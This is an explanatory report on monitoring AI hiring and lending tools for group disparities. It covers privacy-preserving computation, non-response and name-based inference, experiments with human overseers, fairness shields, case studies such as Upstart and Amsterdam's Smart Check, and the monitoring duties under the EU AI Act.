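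The two sides can count the members of a group without seeing who belongs to it by adding up their shares. Suppose three people made the shortlist, and the hidden entries for "belongs to group B" are 1, 0 and 1. If the random numbers are 5, 8 and 3, the employer holds the entries plus those numbers (6, 8 and 4), and the third party holds the negatives of those numbers (−5, −8 and −3). The employer's shares add up to 18 and the third party's to −16. Together they make 2, the number of people from group B on the shortlist, and neither side has learned who they are. The real protocol stores group codes instead of ones and zeros, so it first runs a hidden comparison to test whether each code stands for group B. It then multiplies each hidden result by the employer's decision, adds up the products, and reveals only the group totals and rates.

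The software then adds confidence intervals, compares the gaps with a tolerance and shows them on a dashboard. It can average across employers by weighting each one by its number of applicants or by counting all equally. Counting them equally prevents one large employer with no gap from hiding gaps at several small ones.

The privacy guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol and don't collude. If they combine their shares, they can reconstruct every answer. The third party also briefly sees each answer before splitting it, which could be avoided by splitting it in the candidate's own browser. Frequent updates can also reveal answers. If one application arrives on a given day and the count for group B rises by one, the employer learns that person's group. Publishing new figures only after a batch of answers would make this much harder. Adding random noise to the figures (differential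 privacy) would also help, but He and colleagues avoided it because hiring samples are often small.

### What the tests showed

He and colleagues first ran the protocol on invented hiring data with 10 to 10,000 candidates and compared the results with an ordinary calculation. The average difference was about a billionth, so the encryption causes essentially no loss of accuracy.

They then ran it on the platform's real records from January to June 2024, which held 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 job offers. The run took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is fast enough for a daily report. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues, and most of the work went into joining databases and designing the dashboard. The team found it so hard to set defensible tolerances that it made only limited use of automatic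 alerts.

This is good evidence that the computation works at scale, but the trial left out the hardest part, which is asking real applicants about their ethnic origin. The platform simulated the third party itself and used only sex and age, which candidates had already chosen to provide. The legal argument also depends on asking candidates after they know their result, so that they needn't fear the consequences, but under the protocol as described, they go to the third party once they have submitted their application. An employer would have to resolve this conflict before relying on the consent.

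With few answers, a monitor would also struggle to detect gaps in individual offers. The average offer had 211 applications. If one applicant in five answered, each offer would have about 42 answers, enough to detect only a very large gap. Grouping the answers by job title would give about 640 per title, just above the 590 that an ordinary test needs in the running example.

### Who answers

Low response mainly costs time, but selective response can produce a wrong gap however long the monitor runs. The table applies different response patterns to the running example, in which the tool shortlists 180 of 600 people from group A and 80 of 400 from group B:

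| Who answers | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% of group A and 30% of group B, whatever their result | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% of shortlisted and 30% of rejected people in both groups | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| The same, but only 15% of those rejected from group B | 46% | 50% | −4 points |
| The same, but 45% of those rejected from group B | 46% | 25% | 21 points |

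He and colleagues regard reluctance within a minority as the most difficult case. This reluctance distorts the measured make-up of the applicant pool, but the second row shows that it doesn't change the measured gap in shortlisting rates as long as it doesn't depend on the result. If shortlisted and rejected people respond differently, that can distort the gap too. Asking after the decision makes the consent more valid, but it also makes such a difference in responses more likely.

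An employer can correct the third row because it knows how many people the tool shortlisted and rejected in total. The answers cover 156 of the 260 shortlisted people and 222 of the 740 rejected ones. If each shortlisted respondent counts for 1.67 people and each rejected one for 3.33, the rates return to 30% and 20%. This is a simple case of reweighting, one of the remedies that He and colleagues list. Reweighting fails in the last two rows because rejected people in group B behave differently from those in group A, and the monitor cannot detect this from the answers. The monitor could then report a range of possible gaps, as with missing outcomes, but if few people respond, the range would be too wide to guide a decision.

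### Guessing from names and addresses

A monitor can infer a person's group without anyone's cooperation. The usual approach starts with the person's surname and adjusts for where they live. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, but members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in the applicant's district. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B change from 60 to 40 to 60 to 160, a probability of 27%. This method requires population figures by ethnic origin, which the French and German censuses, for example, don't collect. It also doesn't work for attributes, such as disability, that names and addresses don't reveal.

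Mistakes usually shrink the gap. Suppose 80% of the people whom the monitor places in each group really belong there, and the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions. The inferred group A is then a mixture, with a shortlisting rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. The rate for the inferred group B is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%. A true gap of 10 points appears as 6. In general

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

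where a and b are the shares of each inferred group that the monitor has placed correctly. With a tolerance of 10 points, this monitor would stay silent until the true gap passed 16.7.

Detection also takes much longer. In the running example, the ordinary test would need about 1,800 applications instead of 590 to detect the gap, and about 64,000 instead of 2,400 to show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. The last requirement is so large because the measured gap is only one point above the tolerance.

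Even if a method is 80% accurate, far fewer than 80% of the people it places in a small minority group may belong there. Suppose it recognises 80% of the members of each group, and group B makes up 50 of 1,000 applicants. It correctly places 40 of them in group B, but it also puts 190 people from group A there. Only 17% of the people placed in group B then belong to it, and the monitor measures the 10-point gap as 1.6 points.

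Using probabilities instead of labels can shrink the measured gap further. Under this option, which He and colleagues mention, someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person in that group and 0.2 of a person in group B. If the two groups are equally large and the errors are again unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap falls from 6 points to 3.6.

Errors in assigning people to groups exaggerate a gap when the tool reacts to the same clues as the monitor. Suppose 200 of the 400 applicants from group B have names typical of the group, and the tool shortlists 10% of those 200 but 30% of all other applicants. Group B's true rate is then 20%, which is 10 points below group A's. A monitor that relies on names counts only those 200 as group B and the other 200 as group A, so it reports a gap of 20 points (30% against 10%). It has placed 80% of all applicants correctly,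 the same accuracy that reduced the gap to 6 points in the example above. Addresses can have a similar effect if the tool marks down people from poor districts and the monitor identifies group B mainly by those districts.

If the errors are unrelated to the decisions and the employer knows how accurate the guesses are, it can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by a + b − 1. But it can check both conditions only by comparing the guesses with people's real groups, which again requires sensitive data. A modest, well-designed survey of applicants could be enough, so inference works better as a supplement to self-report than as a replacement.

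### What would settle the dispute

The legal half needs an authoritative reading of Article 4a. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *A view from Brussels*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the guidelines will cover bias detection and that the final version could come by the end of 2026. The guidelines would help monitors most if they stated whether the provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data after release, whether an independent auditor counts as another party, and whether a secret share is still sensitive data when its holder can't read it.

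Testing this in practice would require a trial with a real third party and real applicants, which He and colleagues leave to future research. The trial could start with applicants' sex, which employers often already know. The third party would ask applicants to state their sex voluntarily, with some randomly assigned to be asked before the decision and the others after it. Comparing the gap between men and women among those who answered with the gap in the full records would show how much non-response distorts the result and whether reweighting corrects it. Researchers could also use the records to test guesses of sex from first names.

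The trial would then have to ask about ethnic origin, because people who readily answer a question about sex may still refuse that one. If enough people in each group answered, and repeatedly contacting those who hadn't replied barely changed the gap, employers could monitor ethnic disparities with consent alone. If hardly anyone from the smaller groups answered, the monitor would still have little data on those groups, even with a clear legal right to it.

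## What happens after an alarm

Suppose a monitor has the group labels, enough applications and a sensible threshold, and it correctly raises an alarm. Group B's shortlisting rate stays at 20% until somebody acts. The employer can reopen individual rejections, stop using the tool, press the supplier for a different model, or install software that changes decisions automatically. The evidence that any of these steps makes decisions fairer is much more limited than the evidence that monitors can detect a gap.

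### What a warning should do for an overseer

Baum and colleagues expect two benefits from warnings about individual applicants. One is situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the least, the overseer learns from a warning that a file needs a second look, and with experience she may learn to predict which applicants the tool will misjudge. The other benefit is warranted trust, which means relying on the tool where it works well and rejecting its output where it doesn't. If she gets many warnings, she can also suspend the tool until somebody understands the problem, or restrict it to the applicants it handles properly. Baum and colleagues describe these as potential benefits and call for experiments to test them.

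To run such an experiment, one has to measure how good an overseer is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It separates two things that a simple count of overrides mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily she objects when she is in doubt. The standard measure of sensitivity is

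sensitivity = z(share of unfair outputs she challenges) − z(share of fair outputs she challenges)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table applies it to three imaginary overseers who each review 1,000 decisions, 50 of them unfair:

| Overseer | Unfair decisions challenged | Fair decisions challenged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
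| Slow to object | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 1.5 |
| Quick to object | 30 of 50 (60%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Helped by good warnings | 40 of 50 (80%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 2.6 |

A training course that urges vigilance might turn the slow objector into the quick one. She would then catch twice as many unfair decisions but also challenge five times as many fair ones. Her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell unfair decisions from fair ones, would not improve. Warnings could easily have the same effect. They help in the way Baum and colleagues hope only if they raise sensitivity.

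Langer and colleagues note that an overseer can't be scored on unfairness until someone chooses a standard of fairness, and that the same overseer may do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Professionals who knew the AI might discriminate

The largest relevant experiment suggests that a general warning does little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

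First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then acted as an employer or a lender and made 12 choices, each between two of these people. The professionals earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed.

About a third of them (460) decided alone. Another 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI model that used gender and nationality. This model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The remaining 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and users of the fair model that relying on it would not.

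The professionals followed both models to the same limited extent. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This influence still changed who they chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their own stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions, so neither model replaced their existing biases.

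In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

This is strong evidence that telling people a system may discriminate doesn't make them resist it. It is weaker evidence about runtime monitors, because the warning described the model as a whole and didn't point to any particular applicant. Participants also had a financial reason to ignore the warning, as a recruiter with hiring targets might. The generic hiring model was correct 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, and most participants would have earned more by following either model than by making their own choices.

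The EDPS (2025) warns that simply adding a human overseer is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because that person has too little control over the system. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes the opposite failure, in which an overseer introduces errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes a Joint Research Centre experiment, calls for continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and for giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. A monitor that covers only the tool's recommendations can't track those outcomes or provide that data.

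### A chart that shows the AI's bias

A newer experiment seems more encouraging, but its AI recommendations and bias charts were simulated. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from an adapted version of the COMPAS data. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were right half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated levels of bias.

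For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured how much accuracy differed between Black and White candidates and between men and women. The gaps shrank sharply across the three conditions, and they conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the number of decisions differed too:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected from chance alone |
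|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The last column shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the participants' accuracy. With only four candidates from each group, one lucky guess raises a group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at the rate expected from the extra decisions. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

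The other results don't suggest much of an effect either. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI 57% of the time with the chart and 59% without it. The chart also lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fairness warnings work.

### Files without a warning

Most files will carry no warning. If overseers take the lack of a warning as proof of fairness, as Baum and colleagues fear, they may trust the system too much.

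If an overseer checks unflagged files less carefully, that could cancel the benefit of the monitor. Suppose a tool makes 100 unfair decisions, and an overseer who checks every file by hand finds 30 of them. She then gets a monitor that flags 20 of the 100. If she checks the other files as carefully as before, she finds another 24, for a total of 44. If she stops checking unflagged files, the total falls to 20, and applicants are worse off than they were without the monitor.

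A display could make this less likely by showing how much the monitor was able to check, such as the number of comparisons it tried or the smallest gap it could have detected. But neither experiment above tested what overseers do with unflagged files, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### Letting software change the decisions

If people respond poorly to warnings, an employer may want to take people out of the process. Baum and colleagues oppose fully automatic correction of individual unfairness, because somebody has to judge whether there was a good reason for the difference in treatment. Fairness shields have the narrower purpose of keeping a disparity between groups below a limit.

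*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes software, called a shield, that takes the tool's recommendation for each applicant and makes the final decision. The shield also receives the applicant's group and a penalty for reversing the recommendation. The penalty can be the same for everyone, or higher when the tool is more confident. The shield is designed to keep the gap within the limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, say 100, with the lowest expected total penalty.

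It does this by working backwards. Let v be the lowest expected cost of all the changes still to come. After the last applicant, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. At every earlier point

v = average over possible next applicants of min(v after following the tool, c + v after reversing it)

where c is the cost of reversing that decision. The shield follows the tool unless reversing it now is cheaper in the long run. For demographic parity it needs to remember only how many people from each group have applied and how many it has accepted, so computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

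Suppose, for example, that the gap between two groups' acceptance rates may not exceed 10 percentage points, and 99 of 100 people have applied. The shield has accepted 18 of 59 from group A and 8 of 40 from group B. The last applicant's group now determines the decision, regardless of their CV. If they are from group A, the shield has to reject them, because accepting would bring the gap to 11.7 points and rejecting would bring it to exactly 10. If they are from group B, it has to accept them, because rejecting would leave a gap of 11 points and accepting would reduce it to 8.6.

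The shield needs each person's group at the moment of decision, whereas a monitor can receive it later. The shield also needs the number of decisions in advance and an estimate of the likely mix of future applicants, recommendations and costs. If that estimate is wrong, the gap still ends up within the limit, but the shield may change more decisions than necessary. For equal opportunity, it also needs the true outcome after each decision, which may arrive late or be missing.

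Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with limits from 5 to 20 points. Models with a shield never exceeded the limit, while those without one exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. Shields usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but the loss grew as the limit tightened and was sometimes severe for equal opportunity.

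The 44% overstates how unfair the models were, because in batches of 100, a tool that treats both groups alike can exceed a 10-point limit by chance about a quarter of the time. A shield would then reverse decisions about people to correct a random gap between the groups.

Keeping each batch fair doesn't guarantee a fair year either. Suppose 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply in January, and the shielded tool accepts half of each group. In February, 10 apply from group A and 90 from group B, and it accepts a tenth of each. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in both months, but over the two months combined the tool accepts 46% of group A and 14% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also designed a shield that recalculates its plan at the start of each period using all past decisions. It kept the gap within the limit in every simulated run of ten periods, while two simpler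 designs sometimes failed. Its guarantee no longer holds when too few people from one group have appeared, and the shield then stops intervening.

The shield behaves more strangely when groups arrive very unevenly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers a batch in which the only member of group B arrives last, so that group's acceptance rate must be either 0% or 100%. To be sure of meeting the limit, the shield must accept nearly everyone or reject nearly everyone before that person arrives. It can therefore meet its guarantee on the final number while making absurd decisions along the way. In their coin-toss model of fairness, Cano and colleagues show that software can easily hold an acceptance rate near a target if it doesn't matter how often it intervenes. It can accept whenever the rate so far is at or below the target and reject whenever the rate is above it, ignoring the tool's recommendation.

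### The legal problem with correcting by group

In the example of the last applicant, someone from group A loses a place that an identical person from group B would get. If the groups are men and women, this looks like direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. EU law allows positive action for under-represented groups only within narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. A shield makes no individual assessment. If the penalty for changing a decision rises with the tool's confidence in it, the shield will mostly change borderline cases, which helps to justify its use but probably isn't enough.

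The shield can also meet its limit by rejecting more people from group A without accepting more people from group B. The Court has generally not accepted this remedy.

Data protection adds another difficulty when the groups are ethnic. Article 4a of the AI Act covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so an employer has some basis for arguing that a shield may use sensitive data. But a shield has to feed the group label into the hiring decision, which makes the article's limits on re-use harder to meet than they are for a monitor.

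Cano and colleagues suggest that where a human makes the final decision, a shield could adjust the tool's recommendations before the human sees them. This would ease the legal problem somewhat, but the Joint Research Centre results suggest that recruiters would ignore many of the adjusted recommendations. Changing the tool for everyone is usually safer. If an employer finds that a deduction for career breaks causes the gap, it can remove the deduction, and no applicant's result then depends on their sex.

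### Upstart's credit model

The best-documented attempt to change a model after finding a disparity concerns Upstart, a US lending platform that uses machine learning and unusual data, such as borrowers' education, to approve and price loans. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused Upstart of charging graduates of minority-serving universities more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with help from two analyst firms.

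*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports by the monitor, Relman Colfax, reports no quantitative evidence that any variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The monitor did find that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates than White applicants. Relman Colfax stresses that this comparison didn't adjust for creditworthiness, so it wasn't proof of illegal discrimination. Under the monitor's method, the gap triggered a search for a model that would serve Upstart's business needs with less disparity.

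The search turned up an alternative that would probably have worked, but Relman Colfax reports that Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore couldn't recommend that replacement and instead asked Upstart to apply the same search to its current and future models.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including criteria for finding and adopting less discriminatory models, but refused a very important one. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wanted it to accept an alternative model whose accuracy was likely to fall within the margin of uncertainty around the current model's estimated accuracy. For example, if the current model scores 80%, give or take half a percentage point, an alternative that scores 79.8% would be accurate enough. Upstart argued that this would make its models less accurate. Relman Colfax found the technical arguments unconvincing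 but accepted that a court might side with the company. It warned that lenders may rarely or never adopt an alternative if it has to match the current model's measured accuracy exactly.

According to Protect Borrowers, Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said would substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate the claim. Three years of work by lawyers and statisticians, with the company's cooperation, produced better testing procedures and a dispute over when to act on the results.

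### Advertising, welfare and public employment

Meta's advertising system is the closest thing to a fairness shield in large-scale use. In 2022 the US Department of Justice sued the company over who saw its housing ads, and the settlement put the remedy under a federal court's supervision until June 2026. Meta built software that compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ in their mix of sex or estimated race. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. The target for the end of 2023 was to keep the difference by sex to at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and the difference by race to at most 10% for 81% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance.

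Meta had to meet an enforceable numerical target by a deadline, which gave it a reason to act that Upstart lacked. But the target covered only the mix of people who saw an ad. Meta could in principle meet it by showing the ad less often to the over-represented group, which would not help the other groups.

Amsterdam's city government tested a model called Smart Check that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. A live pilot in 2023 then showed different gaps that disadvantaged Dutch nationals and women, and the city dropped the project. Here a check during real use changed the outcome because the city had treated the pilot as a test that the model could fail.

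The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency shows how hard it is to tell whether a monitor caused an improvement. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing organisation Eticas, found that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, over the same period. Halving both groups' rates would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points, and the cause of the remaining improvement is unclear. There was no record of anyone retraining the system or deliberately intervening, but if the agency had installed a monitor in 2018, people would probably have credited it with the improvement.

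Other gaps remained, such as the agency shortlisting 10.3% of Spanish candidates but 5.8% of those from other EU countries. Language skills might explain part of that difference, but the records didn't include them. The audit recommends a set procedure for responding when a disparity passes a threshold. The audit appeared in August 2026, nearly four years after the last decision it covers, and reports no changes by the agency in response.

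### Who should run the monitor

An operator sees every decision, knows when the model changes and can act the same day, but it also has the most to lose from an alarm. In Barcelona, an agency that wanted a favorable result could have reported the balanced hiring totals and left out the gap in full-time jobs that the auditor found in the same records.

Independent checks can also give very different impressions of the same company, as two reviews of Upstart did. The Student Borrower Protection Center, working from outside, compared otherwise similar borrowers who had attended different universities and found that some paid more. Relman Colfax, which had access to the model, compared applicants by race and sex. It found some higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of the differences exceeded its threshold for practical significance. Both findings can be right,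 because the reviews addressed different questions and Upstart changed how it used education data between them.

An independent auditor can also do little without access to the system. The supplier of Barcelona's search platform did not show the agency or the auditor its matching rules or any fairness tests it had run. Upstart agreed to give Relman Colfax much better access, but Relman Colfax could only recommend changes. Amsterdam checked its own model and then abandoned it, so an operator's review of its own system is not always biased in its favor.

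The operator could reasonably run the software while an outside body chooses the measure, groups and threshold before any data come in. The outside body could then recalculate the results from the same records. The two sides should also agree in advance on what the operator must do after an alarm, because the Upstart arrangement broke down at that point.

### A trial of warnings and their effects

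Researchers could test whether warnings work by giving recruiters realistic files with unfair recommendations planted among them. They would randomly assign each recruiter to see no warnings, warnings from a real monitor, or the same number of warnings on random files. Comparing the two groups that see warnings would show whether the monitor improves judgement or just makes people suspicious. Every recruiter would review the same number of files, and the researchers would count both the fair and the unfair recommendations that recruiters challenged. They would also count the unfair recommendations that recruiters missed in files without a warning, to measure false confidence in those files.

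Such a trial need not be large. To detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of unfair decisions that recruiters catch, it would need roughly 160 planted cases in each condition, such as 16 recruiters with ten cases each. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same recruiter tend to be similar.

A field trial would have to follow, since recruiters may behave differently when nobody has planted the errors. A group of employers could all install the same monitor and record its results from the start, with each employer seeing the alarms only from its own randomly chosen date. Comparing employers who can already see the alarms with those who can't would separate the effect of seeing them from a trend like Barcelona's. The trial would need to measure who gets interviewed and hired. If gaps in those outcomes closed no faster among employers who could see the alarms, regulators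 would have good reason to require employers to act on each alarm instead of just requiring more monitors.

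## What the EU AI Act requires and what a monitor can prove under it

At least nine duties in the AI Act are hard to meet without some record of how a system treats people in use, but the Act doesn't mention runtime fairness monitors. A supplier of a hiring tool therefore has to work out whether those duties add up to a requirement to monitor, and whether a monitor's record would satisfy a regulator.

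### When the duties start and which tools escape them

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

The postponement covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk and most of the duties that follow, but not the articles on post-market monitoring and serious incidents, so the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Both articles formally apply already, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk don't apply yet. The tool's supplier probably has nothing to report before December 2027.

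The Act will apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A model counts as already on the market if its first unit was sold before that date. For example, a supplier that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same model to new employers in 2030, and neither the supplier nor those employers take on the high-risk duties as long as the design stays the same. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which would cover a public employment service like Barcelona's.

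This exemption gives suppliers a reason not to change old tools. If removing a deduction for career breaks counted as a significant design change, a supplier would take on the full set of duties that it could avoid by keeping the deduction. The regulation doesn't define "significant". Non-discrimination law applies to both old and new tools, but applicants have to find the evidence themselves.

### Nine duties a monitor could serve

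The Omnibus changed little in the articles that matter most here. For a tool that shortlists applicants, they work as follows:

| Duty | Who bears it | What it demands | What a monitor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life, using data from post-market monitoring | Gaps measured in real use, to compare with the risks the provider predicted |
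| Data bias (Article 10) | Provider | Examine training, validation and testing data for bias likely to lead to discrimination, and act on it | A sign that the data were inadequate, but no examination of the data themselves |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider, with a parallel duty for the deployer in Article 26 | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Rates by group, if the logs record each decision |
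| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, through the design | Let people understand the system, notice anomalies and override outputs during use | Warnings about individual applicants or trends |
| Accuracy and feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider | An appropriate, consistent level of accuracy; in tools that keep learning, as little risk as possible that biased outputs become future inputs | Error rates by group once outcomes are known, and any change after retraining |
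| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act | The date of the first alarm, and the rates after the fix |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, watch the system's operation, report risks and suspend use if necessary | A regular check that doesn't depend on one recruiter's impressions |
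| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | A steady supply of such data |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, after a warning from the deployer if the deployer notices first | Report within 15 days, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | Early evidence of a possible breach |

An employer's monitoring duty depends heavily on the instructions for use, which the supplier writes. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists following these instructions and monitoring the system as separate tasks, but Article 26 links them by requiring the employer to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions tell the employer to run a fairness monitor with a tolerance of 5 points, the employer has to run it. If they cover only crashes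 and error messages, the employer can do very little and still follow them. The supplier's instructions are therefore the most direct way for a fairness monitor to become a legal duty for an employer.

Of the Act's duties, the Article 15 duty to address feedback loops suits a monitor best. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page lists the risks from systems that keep learning in use as one reason for post-market monitoring. In the running example, group B makes up a third of all qualified applicants (100 of 300) but only 30% of the qualified people on the shortlist (60 of 200). A tool that retrained on its own shortlist would learn from that skewed sample, and a monitor could show whether the gap widened after each round of retraining. But the Article 15 duty covers only tools that keep learning in use. If a supplier freezes its model and sells a retrained version every year, it has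 to deal with the same problem under the rules on training data.

### A duty without a measure or a threshold

None of these articles specifies a fairness measure or sets a maximum gap. Article 9 requires suppliers to test against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand, and the technical documentation must include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. A supplier could therefore pass the tool in the running example by setting the allowed gap at 10 points.

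Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that Article 15 also demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" without fixing a metric or a number. The Commission has explained that accuracy here means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not the share of correct answers. Somebody therefore has to choose the metrics, weigh them against each other, find representative data and decide what level is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each of these choices includes a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

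The choice of metric can change which group appears better served. The documentation has to give accuracy levels for relevant groups as well as overall. In the running example, the tool is right about 500 of the 600 applicants from group A (83%) and 340 of the 400 from group B (85%). A supplier could truthfully report that the tool is slightly more accurate for group B, even though a qualified person has a 60% chance of being shortlisted in group B and a 70% chance in group A. Accuracy hides this difference because most of the tool's correct decisions are rejections of unqualified people.

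Standards could in principle fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. If a standard on bias set a measure and a threshold, most suppliers would probably treat that threshold as a legal requirement.

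This seems unlikely. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted no standard explaining the accuracy requirement. They expect the planned standard to set out how to choose and document metrics but leave the hard choices to suppliers, because European standards usually avoid contested value judgements and experts disagree about acceptable error rates. A standard on bias would face even more disagreement. One is being developed, but it is unclear how close it is to adoption. In July 2026, the European Union still described the standards as delayed.

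The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template for monitoring plans, to give suppliers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. Even if the template includes group rates, a supplier could therefore leave them out of its plan without automatically breaking the law.

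### Is there a legal duty to monitor?

Biewer and colleagues claim that the EU AI Act requires runtime fairness monitoring if nothing else makes human oversight effective. They start from Article 14, which requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use and prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights. Unfair scores are such a risk. Baum and colleagues add that overseers can't intervene reliably if they can't tell whether a score is unfair, and that they can oversee a system effectively only with technical measures that help them understand it at runtime.

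The legal starting point is sound. Article 14 even requires that an overseer be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. But that requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article concerns product design, so at most it would oblige the supplier to include a monitor.

The argument is weakest in its condition that nothing else makes oversight effective. A supplier could argue that it is enough for an overseer to run each CV twice, read a random sample of rejections or look at quarterly rates by group. Even if no alternative made oversight effective, the supplier could comply by not selling the tool. The argument also depends on a monitor making oversight effective, which experiments with overseers haven't shown so far. If a monitor doesn't improve oversight, Article 14 can hardly require one for that purpose.

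A better legal case for counting decisions by group rests on Articles 9 and 72. The supplier of a hiring tool can't plausibly leave discrimination off its list of foreseeable risks, because the Act's preamble gives discrimination as a reason for classing recruitment tools as high-risk. The supplier then has to take measures against that risk and check, with data from real use, that the system still complies. It is hard to see how the supplier could do this without ever comparing the rates for, say, women and men.

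However, calculating the gaps between groups once or twice a year might well be enough. Article 72, as given on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires suppliers to collect data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, but sets no interval. The most plausible reading is that suppliers of hiring tools must measure these gaps while the tools are in use, but can use periodic audits instead of a runtime monitor. The case that employers must measure them is weaker still, since Article 4a permits employers to look for bias but doesn't require it.

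### The employer has the decisions and the supplier has the duty

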